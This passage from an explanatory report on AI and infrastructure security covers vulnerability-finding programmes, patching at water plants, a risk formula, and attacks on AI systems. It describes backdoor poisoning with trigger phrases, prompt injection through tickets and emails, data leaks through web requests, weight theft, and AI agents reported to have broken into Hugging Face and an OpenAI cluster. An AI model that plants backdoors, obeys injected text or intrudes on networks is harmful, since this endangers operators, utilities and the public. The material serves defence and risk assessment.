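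### What defenders found and what they fixed

Anthropic tried to use the head start through Project Glasswing. From April 2026, about 50 partners searched their own software with Mythos Preview, and within weeks they had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

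Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Few of the results had led to a fix by late May:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
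| Fixed | 75 |

The number of fixes was low partly because it was still early, and maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But Anthropic acknowledges that people could not check and repair flaws as fast as the model found them, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

The situation had not improved much by September, when Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. He works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Of 26,153 findings, the ledger listed 202 as fixed. That is 0.8% of the total but about 8% of the roughly 2,500 findings that had reached a maintainer, which is a fairer measure of the repair work. Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures.

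Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its checked findings are real, because the ledger has more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. But withdrawn and duplicate entries make up 9% of the ledger, about what we would expect if Anthropic's figure were right. He has better evidence that Claude exaggerates severity. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on the blog Schneier on Security, responded to the May figures by complaining that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release.

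Two British trials show how much faster an organisation can act when it owns the system. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, staff spent two weeks using AI models to attack a copy of the institute's own research platform, starting with an ordinary researcher's access. The models found a five-step route to other researchers' data, and one did so for less than £150 in fees. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the route. AISI fixed the fault, and fees for the whole exercise came to under £1,000.

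Scanning the source code took the most staff time because experienced engineers had to sort out the false and exaggerated alarms, though it had looked like the easiest method. Of AISI's defences, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity as a security event, while a more advanced one detected some of it.

The other trial covered published code from nine government organisations. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, reports that teams found 407 weaknesses in a month for £13,000 in model fees, about £32 each, excluding staff time. Some were already known and had other protections in place. The departments found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. They fixed all the critical ones, but the centre warns that finding a weakness isn't the same as fixing it.

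Both trials covered office and web systems, so their speed may not carry over to pumps and controllers. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing in June, including some in power and water. Results from the power and water organisations would be more relevant to plants, especially if Anthropic published how many fixes had reached working equipment.

### Patching an office and patching a plant

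Even offices now have trouble fixing software flaws fast enough. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November 2026, compared with an average of around 100 a month in 2025. Offices can cope by fixing the most urgent flaws first, since only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 catalogued in 2026 were on CISA's list of flaws known to be exploited. CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix one flaw on that list. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Haigh, of the NCSC, now advises organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days".

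A water plant often can't do this. Updating a controller may mean restarting it, which stops whatever it controls. If the new software behaves differently, the operators may not find out until a pump malfunctions. The lack of time for testing, which Thapa and colleagues list among the constraints on infrastructure, is therefore a safety problem. They also mention components that operators can't inspect and processes where timing is critical. An update that slightly delays a safety signal could be more dangerous than the flaw it fixes.

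The difference matters more as attackers get faster at turning a published fix into an exploit. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 worked out how to attack six versions of Firefox from fixes that had not yet reached users, for about $1,000 each. Software makers are trying to get fixes to users sooner. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, lets some customers install AI-written fixes before its engineers have finished checking them. An office might try such a fix on a spare machine first, but a plant with only one controller has nowhere to try it.

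Suppose an office installs each fix after 14 days, while a plant installs fixes only at its yearly shutdown, an average wait of six months. If attackers need 30 days to write an exploit, the office is never exposed and the plant is exposed for about 154 days. If AI cuts the 30 days to one, the office is exposed for 13 days and the plant for about 182. Faster exploits therefore remove the office's protection but add only about 18% to the plant's exposure, because the plant was already exposed for most of the six months.

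Attackers still usually get into a plant through its office network, so that network's exposure matters to the plant as well. For the controllers themselves, AI may make more difference by reducing the effort needed to write exploits for equipment that few attackers used to target.

Quick patching also doesn't help against a zero-day. Help Net Security reports that a suspected Chinese espionage group exploited a flaw in VMware's server software for more than two months before a fix existed. A utility can prepare with protections that don't depend on a particular fix, such as second login checks, safer default settings and thorough logs. Haigh also recommends taking old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them. If the old system controls the town's pumps, the utility can disconnect it from the internet but can't simply switch it off.

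### Estimating the number of physical events

An attack on a plant has to pass several stages, and the expected number of physical events in a year depends on all of them:

expected events = attempts × chance of entry × chance of reaching OT × chance of a physical effect

Anterola, Ball and colleagues treat success as a single probability in their formula for expected harm. Splitting it into three probabilities, each applying only to the attacks that got through the previous stage, makes it easier to see which parts are supported by evidence.

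In a hypothetical example, attackers make 1,000 attempts a year on a country's utilities. They get into 5% of the office networks they target, reach OT in 10% of those, and cause a physical effect in 10% of the cases where they reach OT. AI then doubles the number of attempts and the chance of entry but leaves the other two rates unchanged.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 2,000 |
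| Entries | 50 (5%) | 200 (10%) |
| Intrusions that reach OT | 5 (10%) | 20 (10%) |
| Physical effects | 0.5 (10%) | 2 (10%) |

The expected number of events rises fourfold, from one every two years to two a year. If events happen independently, the chance of at least one in a given year rises from 39% to 86%.

Doubling the attempts raises the expected number of events by less if the new attackers are less skilled than the existing ones. Suppose the additional 1,000 attempts come from novices who get in 1% of the time, while everyone else still gets in 5% of the time. Entries would rise from 50 to 60, and expected events from 0.5 to 0.6. Anyone who uses the formula therefore has to specify whose attempts they are counting.

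### The factor with the least evidence

The number of attempts is uncertain because investigators see only some of them, but the incident reports show that attackers often use AI. The chance of entry has the most evidence. Vapor Panda, the espionage group that used ARTEX, compromised at least nine of more than 200 organisations, or about 4%. In Zero Energy, the two Astra models succeeded in all 23 completed runs, although they started with access to the network. Help Net Security adds that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Estimates also go out of date quickly. According to Engadget, the NCSC advises organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

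There is less evidence about moving from the office network to the plant's control systems. Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, but nobody was defending that network. Claude's password guesses failed at the Mexican water utility. Neither result gives a success rate for real utilities, and that rate must differ greatly between a plant with separate logins and one that still uses a default password.

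There is the least evidence about the chance of a physical effect, because the industrial tests did not measure lasting disruption and no published case clearly connects an attacker's use of AI with physical damage at a utility. A short record without damage would be only weak evidence that the chance is low. If investigators knew of five AI-assisted intrusions into control systems, none with a physical effect, the true chance per intrusion could still be as high as 45%, because at that rate five intrusions would all have no physical effect about 5% of the time.

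The formula multiplies its factors, so this gap affects the result as much as a gap in any other factor would. With the other numbers in the "before" column unchanged, a 1% chance of a physical effect gives 0.05 events a year, and a 50% chance gives 2.5. Tests with operators in a laboratory plant could narrow that range, but better hacking benchmarks won't.

An overflowing tank and a week without water would each count as one event with a physical effect, so expected damage also depends on the average loss per event. If nine in ten events cost $1 million and the tenth costs $500 million, the average is $50.9 million. The expected annual loss is then about $25 million at 0.5 events a year and about $102 million at two. The $500 million events account for 98% of that loss, so an estimate based only on ordinary incidents would miss nearly all of it.

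The formula also treats plants as separate, but failures can spread through the software, suppliers and services that infrastructure shares, as Thapa and colleagues emphasise. Their framework describes these connections without assigning probabilities to them. An average of 0.5 events a year could mean one damaged plant every two years, or ten plants failing together once every twenty years because they use the same controller software. Ten simultaneous failures would be much harder to deal with, since the plants would compete for the same repair crews and spare parts.

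Some attacks cause serious losses without reaching OT. Colonial Pipeline stopped deliveries after an attack on its business systems. Engadget mentions that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, were down for days after what it describes as an AI-powered hack. An estimate that counts only physical events leaves out such cases, even though the interruption harms people who depend on a payment or a fuel delivery.

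### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Attackers may gain from AI before defenders do, because finding a flaw is faster than getting rid of it. An attacker can use an exploit as soon as it works, while a defender has to confirm the flaw, write a fix, test it and persuade everyone to install it. Anthropic expects a dangerous "interim period" for this reason, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that analysts think the advantage may shift to attackers until defenders deploy AI on a similar scale. The Glasswing figures and the Firefox test support this view.

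Defenders may still gain more than attackers in the end. A software maker can search its code before anyone else sees it, and a single fix protects every customer who installs it. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, argued that the new models let security teams get ahead of threats (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*). He said they were finding flaws in government systems that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to find. Anthropic hopes defenders will gain a permanent advantage.

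Fixing flaws prevents more attacks if attackers and defenders tend to find the same ones. If there are so many flaws that their searches rarely overlap, fixing thousands may make little difference. There is some evidence of overlap. Hackaday quotes the developers of OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program, as having seen "a number of cases" in which a researcher independently found a flaw that AI tools had already identified. Garrity counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Overlap helps defenders in the long run, but for now it makes a backlog of unfixed flaws more dangerous, because an attacker with a similar model may find them too.

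The long-run argument is weaker for plants. A controller that nobody can update does not benefit from a better version of its software. New flaws may also keep appearing. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that people with little programming experience now use AI to write software, some of which ends up in companies' systems.

They also argue that neglected basic security is the more immediate problem. Basic failings still account for most successful intrusions, and the AI-assisted campaigns they reviewed exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. They say AI "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound". AISI has since published the results from Zero Energy, which make that claim harder to defend. It could still hold, because the agents had a head start and faced no human defenders.

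The claim that most intrusions exploit basic failings still holds up well, and it is compatible with concern about AI. A factory password is more dangerous when more people have a tool that can recognise the controller it protects. Haigh acknowledges that none of his advice is new, but says it is more urgent. In the invented example, AI raised the expected number of events from 0.5 to 2 a year. If utilities then halved both the chance of entry and the chance of reaching OT, by adding a second login check and properly separating the plant network, the number would fall back to 0.5 without updating any controllers.

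## Attacks on AI models through their data and inputs

An outsider can influence an AI model without a password, through the text it learns from or the documents it reads while in use. Two-factor authentication and separate networks can keep intruders off a utility's computers, but they don't stop an AI system from reading text written by outsiders. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies such attacks by what the attacker controls and what they want. An attacker may want to make the system unusable, make it give wrong results, obtain private information or, with a generative model, get round the developer's restrictions.

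| Attack | What the attacker controls | Example at a utility |
|---|---|---|
| Altered input (evasion) | The item a model has to classify | Network traffic shaped so that an intrusion detector rates it as normal |
| Data poisoning | Part of the training data | A web page that teaches a model a hidden response to a certain phrase |
| Data extraction | Questions to the model | Repeated questions that bring out plant drawings |
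| Jailbreak | The user's own messages | A false story that gets a model to help with an attack |
| Prompt injection | Documents, emails or web pages the model reads | A maintenance ticket with a hidden instruction for an operator's assistant |

NIST calls an attack delivered through documents "indirect prompt injection" because the attacker isn't the user, who is often the victim. Stealing or altering the model's weights requires a different kind of access.

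Altered inputs mainly threaten predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts things and still accounts for most industrial uses of AI. In one well-known case, small changes to an image made a vision system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which changes will shift its output most. Without a copy, the attacker has to use trial and error, or develop the attack on a similar model and hope it also works on the target. Researchers have fooled intrusion detectors and malware detectors as well as vision systems, so a utility shouldn't treat a lack of alerts from an AI monitor as proof that nobody has broken in.

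Data extraction works because models memorise some of their training data. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have obtained email addresses from certain models at rates above 8%, though the models sometimes matched addresses to the wrong people. The hidden instructions a company gives its chatbot are easier to extract. With some models, asking a small fixed set of questions recovered more than 60% of these instructions. An assistant that searches a company's files may repeat their contents to anyone who asks, which could give an intruder drawings and repair records that are otherwise hard to get.

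Differential privacy, which adds random noise during training, gives a mathematical guarantee against some of these leaks. In its basic form, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is set by the developer. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1. Vassilev and colleagues note that the 2020 US census used an ε of 19.61, which allows a factor of about 330 million. That formal guarantee was very weak, though the practical protection may have been much better. The guarantee also covers only the training data, so it does not protect files that an assistant opens while answering a question.

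### How 250 documents can poison a model

Developers collect training data from the public web, where anyone can publish. The usual assumption was that an attacker would have to control a certain share of the data to poison a model, which becomes impractical as training sets grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, a British institute for AI and data science.

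The researchers trained models from scratch at four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Each model learned from about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found uses computing efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount of data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

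Each poisoned document began with part of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after the trigger. The model would produce gibberish when its input contained the phrase and behave normally otherwise. They chose gibberish because they could measure it without training the model further.

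To check for the backdoor, the researchers gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the answers' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with what an attacker would need if success depended on controlling 0.1% of the data, a share used in earlier research.

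| | 600-million-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Poisoned documents that make up 0.1% | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |

One person could write and publish 250 documents, but 155,000 would take an organised campaign that somebody might notice. If the number of documents needed stays fixed, collecting more data doesn't dilute the attack. Collecting from more websites may even help attackers by giving them more places to publish. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of one common training set. Vassilev and colleagues also describe attackers buying abandoned web addresses that appear in a published list of training sources and replacing the pages.

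Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may explain why the extra clean data made so little difference. The researchers also suspect that the attack needs poisoned examples in a certain number of separate training steps to work. In a smaller experiment, packing many poisoned examples into the same step made each one less effective.

A trigger could also make a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. The researchers then poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. This taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, to comply with harmful requests when they contained the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect. A utility that fine-tunes a model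 on its maintenance logs should therefore check who can write to them, because a few hundred bad entries may be enough to compromise the model even if the archive is large.

It is much less clear that 250 documents could make a commercial model dangerous. The largest model in the study was small, and a training set of 11 trillion tokens would be about 42 times the size of the largest one tested. Anthropic describes the result as applying to simple backdoors that trigger "low-stakes behaviors". Recommending the wrong valve at one particular plant is more complicated than producing gibberish, and may take more examples to teach. The study also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the original training data survives realistic safety training. Extra training on clean data gradually weakened the German backdoor, but earlier research cited in the study found that some backdoors persisted.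 An attacker would also have to get the trigger to the finished model, for instance by putting it in a document the model will read.

Ordinary testing is a poor defence because the model behaves normally until it sees the trigger. Filtering the training data helps by forcing the attacker to plant more poisoned documents. A filter that removed 60% of them would leave 100 of the 250, which was too few in the experiment, but the attacker could plant 625 and still have 250 left. If the filter caught 99%, the attacker would need to plant 25,000. Developers can also check a digital fingerprint of each downloaded file. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since the publisher recorded the fingerprint, but the file could already have contained poison by then.

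Defenders have the advantage of acting after the attacker. The attacker has to commit to a set of documents, and the developer can then inspect the data and the trained model for as long as it likes before release.

### Why models obey text they should only read

Prompt injection needs no access to training and can work within minutes of someone sending an email. David C (2025), a technical director at Britain's NCSC, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why it has been so hard to stop. SQL is a language that websites use to query their databases. In SQL injection, attackers typed database commands into a field on a web page, and the database ran them. Programmers can now prevent this reliably by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

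A language model has no equivalent separation. The scaffold joins the developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token. Developers can label the documents as untrusted and train the model to ignore instructions inside them. This makes the model less likely to follow those instructions, but nothing in its design rules it out. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

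Vassilev and colleagues list several consequences that researchers have demonstrated. Text in a document can make an assistant summarise its sources wrongly, stop using one of its tools or work through a long, pointless task before it answers. An assistant that handles email could be made to forward private messages to the attacker or send the hostile text to everyone in the user's address book. In another experiment, a single document planted in a company's searchable files influenced the assistant's answers.

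Criminals and spies have also manipulated models through their inputs in real attacks. GTG-1002 used a cover story to get Claude to help with its break-ins. This was a jailbreak, since the attackers were the users and didn't need to hide instructions in a document.

Text can also stop a model from doing its task without containing an instruction for it. Commercial models refused to analyse Hugging Face's logs because the logs contained attack commands. The intruders hadn't planned this, but an attacker could deliberately fill logs with such text to slow down a security team.

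### How often prompt injection succeeds

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it published results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Attackers' success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. If each attempt on Sol had had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 would have succeeded about 38% of the time. The attempts evidently weren't independent, perhaps because some situations are much easier to exploit than others.

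A fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers change their approach when one fails. Anthropic therefore also used attackers who refine their methods. The results below are for models that reason before they answer. The safeguards are programs that check what the agent reads and, in the browser test, what it is about to do.

| Agent's task | Attempts allowed | Model | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
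|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% of attempts; 23 scenarios | 2.09%; 15 scenarios |
| | | Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%; 13 scenarios | 0.18%; 4 scenarios |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14%; 7 scenarios | 5.11%; 8 scenarios |
| | | Claude Opus 5 | 0.54%; 1 scenario | 0.25%; 1 scenario |
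| Browsing the web | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5%; 81 scenarios | 0.08%; 1 scenario |
| | | Claude Opus 5 | 3.70%; 11 scenarios | 0%; no scenarios |

Success rates per attempt and per scenario can give very different impressions of the risk. In the coding test, only about one attempt in 180 succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards, but repeated attempts led to at least one success in almost a third of the scenarios. In the computer test, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where the attacker's chance was about 7.5% per attempt. The average across all scenarios was 0.54%, which would understate the risk to a company whose system resembled the vulnerable scenario.

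The figures may be too high or too low for a real deployment. Anthropic considers its tests generous to the attacker, who knows the scenario and can keep trying without being caught. That assessment is fair for a system built in-house, but an attacker can rent a popular commercial assistant and practise on it in private. The attacker in the coding test had developed its methods on older models, so one trained directly against Opus 5 might do better. Anthropic also ran these tests on its own products, though Gray Swan supplied the attack tool for coding and computer use.

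Progress has nevertheless been fast. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, attackers with 200 attempts beat Claude Opus 4.6's safeguards 57.1% of the time when it operated a computer through its screen. That is equivalent to 8 of 14 scenarios, so if Anthropic used the same set in July, the number of scenarios in which attackers succeeded fell from eight to one in five months. But a newer or more capable model isn't always harder to fool. Without safeguards, 29.7% of browser attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, compared with 0.93% against the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.

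*Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, from The Decoder, takes its headline from the perfect browser score. It also cites OpenAI's earlier statement that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Both could be right, because an attack success rate can become very low without reaching zero. If attackers could break 2.3% of all such scenarios, a test of 129 scenarios would still find no successful attacks about 5% of the time. A company with millions of browsing sessions would need much stronger evidence before relying on a rate of zero.

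### What each defence guarantees

David C recommends relying more on ordinary software that limits what the model can do and less on keeping hostile text away from it. Such limits can hold even when an attacker's text persuades the model.

| Defence | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to ignore instructions in documents | Nothing; it lowers the success rate | A new wording may work |
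| Filters that look for hostile text or dangerous actions | Nothing; they lower the success rate | The attacker may find text that deceives the filter and the model |
| Limited permissions, enforced by ordinary software | The model can't take an action it has no permission for | Bad advice, and misuse of the permissions it does have |
| Keeping untrusted text away from the model that controls the tools | The text can't directly choose an action | False information can still pass between the two models |

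Training and filters are still worth having. In the browser test, the safeguards reduced successful attempts against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%. Safeguards work best when they fail for different reasons, so Anthropic checks incoming text and outgoing actions separately. A filter that blocks known phrases is much weaker, because an attacker can reword the instruction. Filters built on language models can also share the weaknesses of the model they protect.

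Limited permissions give a firmer guarantee, provided the limits are set outside the model. If the model's account has no right to delete files, a delete command will fail whatever the model has read, whereas an instruction not to delete files is only more text, which the model may not follow. David C passes on the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let that stranger do.

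A developer can separate trusted from untrusted input by using two models. The first reads an incoming email but has no tools, and it may pass only a few fixed items, such as a date and an order number, to the second, which has the tools but never sees the email. An attacker can still supply a false order number, but can't slip in a command to forward the company's files. This design makes the system less useful, because the second model can't respond to anything in the email that the fixed items leave out.

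### Testing an assistant in a control room

Suppose a water utility gives its operators an AI assistant that can read plant data and documents but can't change any settings. It answers questions, summarises alarms and suggests repairs. An assessor should begin by listing every source the assistant reads and who could add text to each one.

| What the assistant reads | Who could plant text | What an outsider might achieve |
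|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings and alarms | Someone already inside the plant network | A false picture of the process |
| Equipment manuals | The manufacturer, or anyone who can change the stored files | A wrong repair procedure |
| Maintenance tickets | Staff and contractors | Advice to close the wrong valve |
| Incoming email | Anyone with the address | Bad advice, or a leak of plant drawings |
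| Weather pages on the web | Whoever controls the page | The same as with email |

The assessor then lists what the assistant can do: display text on the operator's screen, search the utility's files and open web pages. Opening a page sends a request to someone else's computer, and the web address in that request can carry stolen information. An assistant with no access to the controls could therefore still leak the plant's drawings. In some programs, loading an image to display with an answer can leak information the same way.

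The worst action an outsider could cause is probably a mistake by the operator. The assistant might leave an important alarm out of its summary, or recommend closing a valve that should stay open. The grid operator in Thapa and colleagues' example made the same kind of mistake. An outsider might also make the assistant useless during an emergency, which would matter a lot if the operators depended on it.

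To measure the risk, the assessor can set up a copy of the system that is disconnected from the plant and insert a harmless instruction in each source, such as one to include a nonsense word in the answer. The assessor should keep the results for each source separate, because an average could hide a source whose planted instructions the assistant often follows. The assessor should also give a skilled attacker several days to adapt to the system, since a fixed list of known attacks would test only whether the assistant resists those.

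The assessor also needs to test the operators, by mixing a few wrong recommendations with correct ones in a simulator and counting how many of the wrong ones they follow. Suppose a contractor with 15 hostile tickets has a 2% chance of getting a dangerous recommendation onto the screen, and operators follow one such recommendation in ten. The chance of a wrong action is then 0.2%. If the utility let the assistant carry out its own recommendations, the chance would rise to 2%, because no operator would be there to reject them.

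Several changes would reduce the risk without making the assistant useless:

- The utility removes its access to email and the web, and blocks it from loading outside images. The operators can get a weather forecast elsewhere.
- A separate model reads the tickets and passes on only the equipment number, the date and a fault code from a fixed list.
- The existing control screens keep showing every alarm, so the assistant can't hide one by leaving it out.
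- Each recommendation appears next to the passage in the manual that supports it.
- The system records what the assistant reads and does, and alerts staff when it tries something it has no permission to do. Attackers usually need several tries, so a failed one may give early warning.

The utility also has to check that its equipment blocks the assistant from writing to controllers, rather than relying only on the assistant's instructions. If the assistant runs on the office side of a gateway that only lets data out of the plant network, it can't send a command to a controller, whatever it reads. If it runs inside the plant network under an operator's login, the restriction may depend on the model following its instructions.

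A contractor could still enter a false fault code, with or without AI, and a poisoned manual could still mislead both the assistant and the operator. David C advises against using a language model where an organisation can't tolerate the risk that remains. The utility might reasonably accept that risk for planning next month's repairs, but not for decisions an operator has to make in thirty seconds. It should repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model, because resistance to prompt injection can vary widely even between models from one company.

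## Attacks on model weights, software pipelines and AI computing

A utility can control what its assistant reads and does, but it usually depends on someone else for the model. A developer gathered the training data, built software from other people's code libraries, trained the model on a cluster of specialised chips and stored the weights. The utility then rents the model over the internet, or downloads an open-weight one from a sharing site. An intruder could do damage at any of these points.

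| Point | What an intruder could steal | What an intruder could alter | What an intruder could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data stores | Private records | The examples a model learns from | Training, by deleting the data |
| Code libraries | Logins on machines that install them | The programs that train or run the model | Systems that rely on the library |
| Training cluster | Research code and computing time | The training run | The training run |
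| Weights | The finished model | The model's behaviour | The service, if no clean copy is left |
| Model-sharing site | Private models and customers' logins | Files that other people download | Downloads |
| Access keys | Paid use of a model | The customer's stored files and settings | The customer's service, by using up its quota |
| Data centre | Computing time | Power and cooling settings | The service for every customer |

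### What a thief gains from the weights

A model's weights are the product of its training, so someone who steals them avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. At the time, running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

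A thief also gets the model without most of its safeguards. Classifiers, usage limits and account bans run on the developer's machines, and the thief can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, just as with an open-weight model. The developer can't recall the stolen copy. RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta language model and one from the French company Mistral.

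Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview gave defenders a lead of about five months. A thief who published the weights would have ended that lead the same day. A state that wanted the model for its own espionage would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Fewer attackers would then have the model, but defenders would not know about the theft.

Criminals also target less famous models. Channel Insider's *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* reports that Google saw attackers target companies' own AI models, code and prompts in sectors including health care and government. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated several related cases of theft and extortion. A hospital might pay to keep its model private even if a hacker would have little use for it.

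### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. Only five are specific to AI. The others include stolen passwords, bribery, planted job candidates, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. RAND found that attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 against real targets of some kind.

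Partial protection is weak because attackers have many routes. If a developer faces nine independent kinds of attack, each with a 5% chance of success in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 37%. Making one of the nine impossible lowers that chance only to 34%.

RAND therefore defined five security levels by the strongest attacker a system could probably stop, and listed protections for each. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

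| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the protections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Second login checks and a record of access to sensitive files |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, control over every copy, and outside reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | An interface that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
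| 4 | Leading state groups in most of their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| 5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND considered level 5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about levels 4 and 5. Some thought level 3 would be enough against anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

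Experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Such limits could slow theft because the largest models' weights take up terabytes. An intruder could copy 2 terabytes over a one-gigabit connection in about four and a half hours, but the copy would take about 23 days if the hardware let out only one megabyte a second. Because text is compact, that rate could still carry about 250,000 tokens a second to customers. Some experts thought such limits would hardly affect normal use, while others thought they would severely harm it and still not work. Slowing a thief also helps only if somebody notices the theft in time, and Anthropic took months to discover its own agents' break-ins.

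Limiting how fast data can leave a network does not protect the techniques that make AI training more efficient, because a researcher can reveal one in a conversation or a conference talk. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to these techniques. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it, which also slows research. Someone who learns the techniques and has the necessary chips can build better models than the one they would get by stealing weights.

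### Where developers stand

RAND did not design its levels as a standard that companies must meet, and outsiders have little information about which levels developers have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk on protecting closed models, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were just finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, and that the most advanced might have some of level 4. This is one person's judgement rather than an audit, and the speaker noted that none of this information was public. If the estimate is right, most developers could keep out opportunistic criminals but probably not a determined state.

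A developer at level 3 should have evidence of it. RAND's level 2 already includes mandatory outside reviews, and level 3 adds attacks by an elite external team with access to the system's design and code. The developer could publish who carried out the tests, how far they got and how long the staff took to notice, without revealing unfixed weaknesses.

RAND's 2024 security levels may also be too lenient now. RAND associated access to large numbers of zero-days with state groups, but GPT-6 Astra has since found zero-days in several products during tests. A criminal group with a comparable model could therefore have some of the abilities that RAND expected only from states, and a developer might need level 4 protections to stop the attackers that level 3 was meant for.

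Level 3 also has to cover a new kind of insider, the AI agent. RAND had people in mind, such as disgruntled employees, but developers now run thousands of agents inside their own networks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also gained administrative control of an OpenAI research cluster. Background checks and security training don't work on an agent, so the developer has to rely on limiting its permissions and monitoring it.

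### Training on a rival's answers

A company can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of tasks to another, usually stronger, model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It can also have the stronger model grade its own model's attempts at the tasks, then reward the attempts that get high grades. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

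RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes because a good imitation could serve some of a thief's purposes. The result is a different model, though, and may have picked up the original's coding ability and little else. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is plausible, but the company that trains the new model chooses its safeguards, whereas a thief with stolen weights can remove the existing ones.

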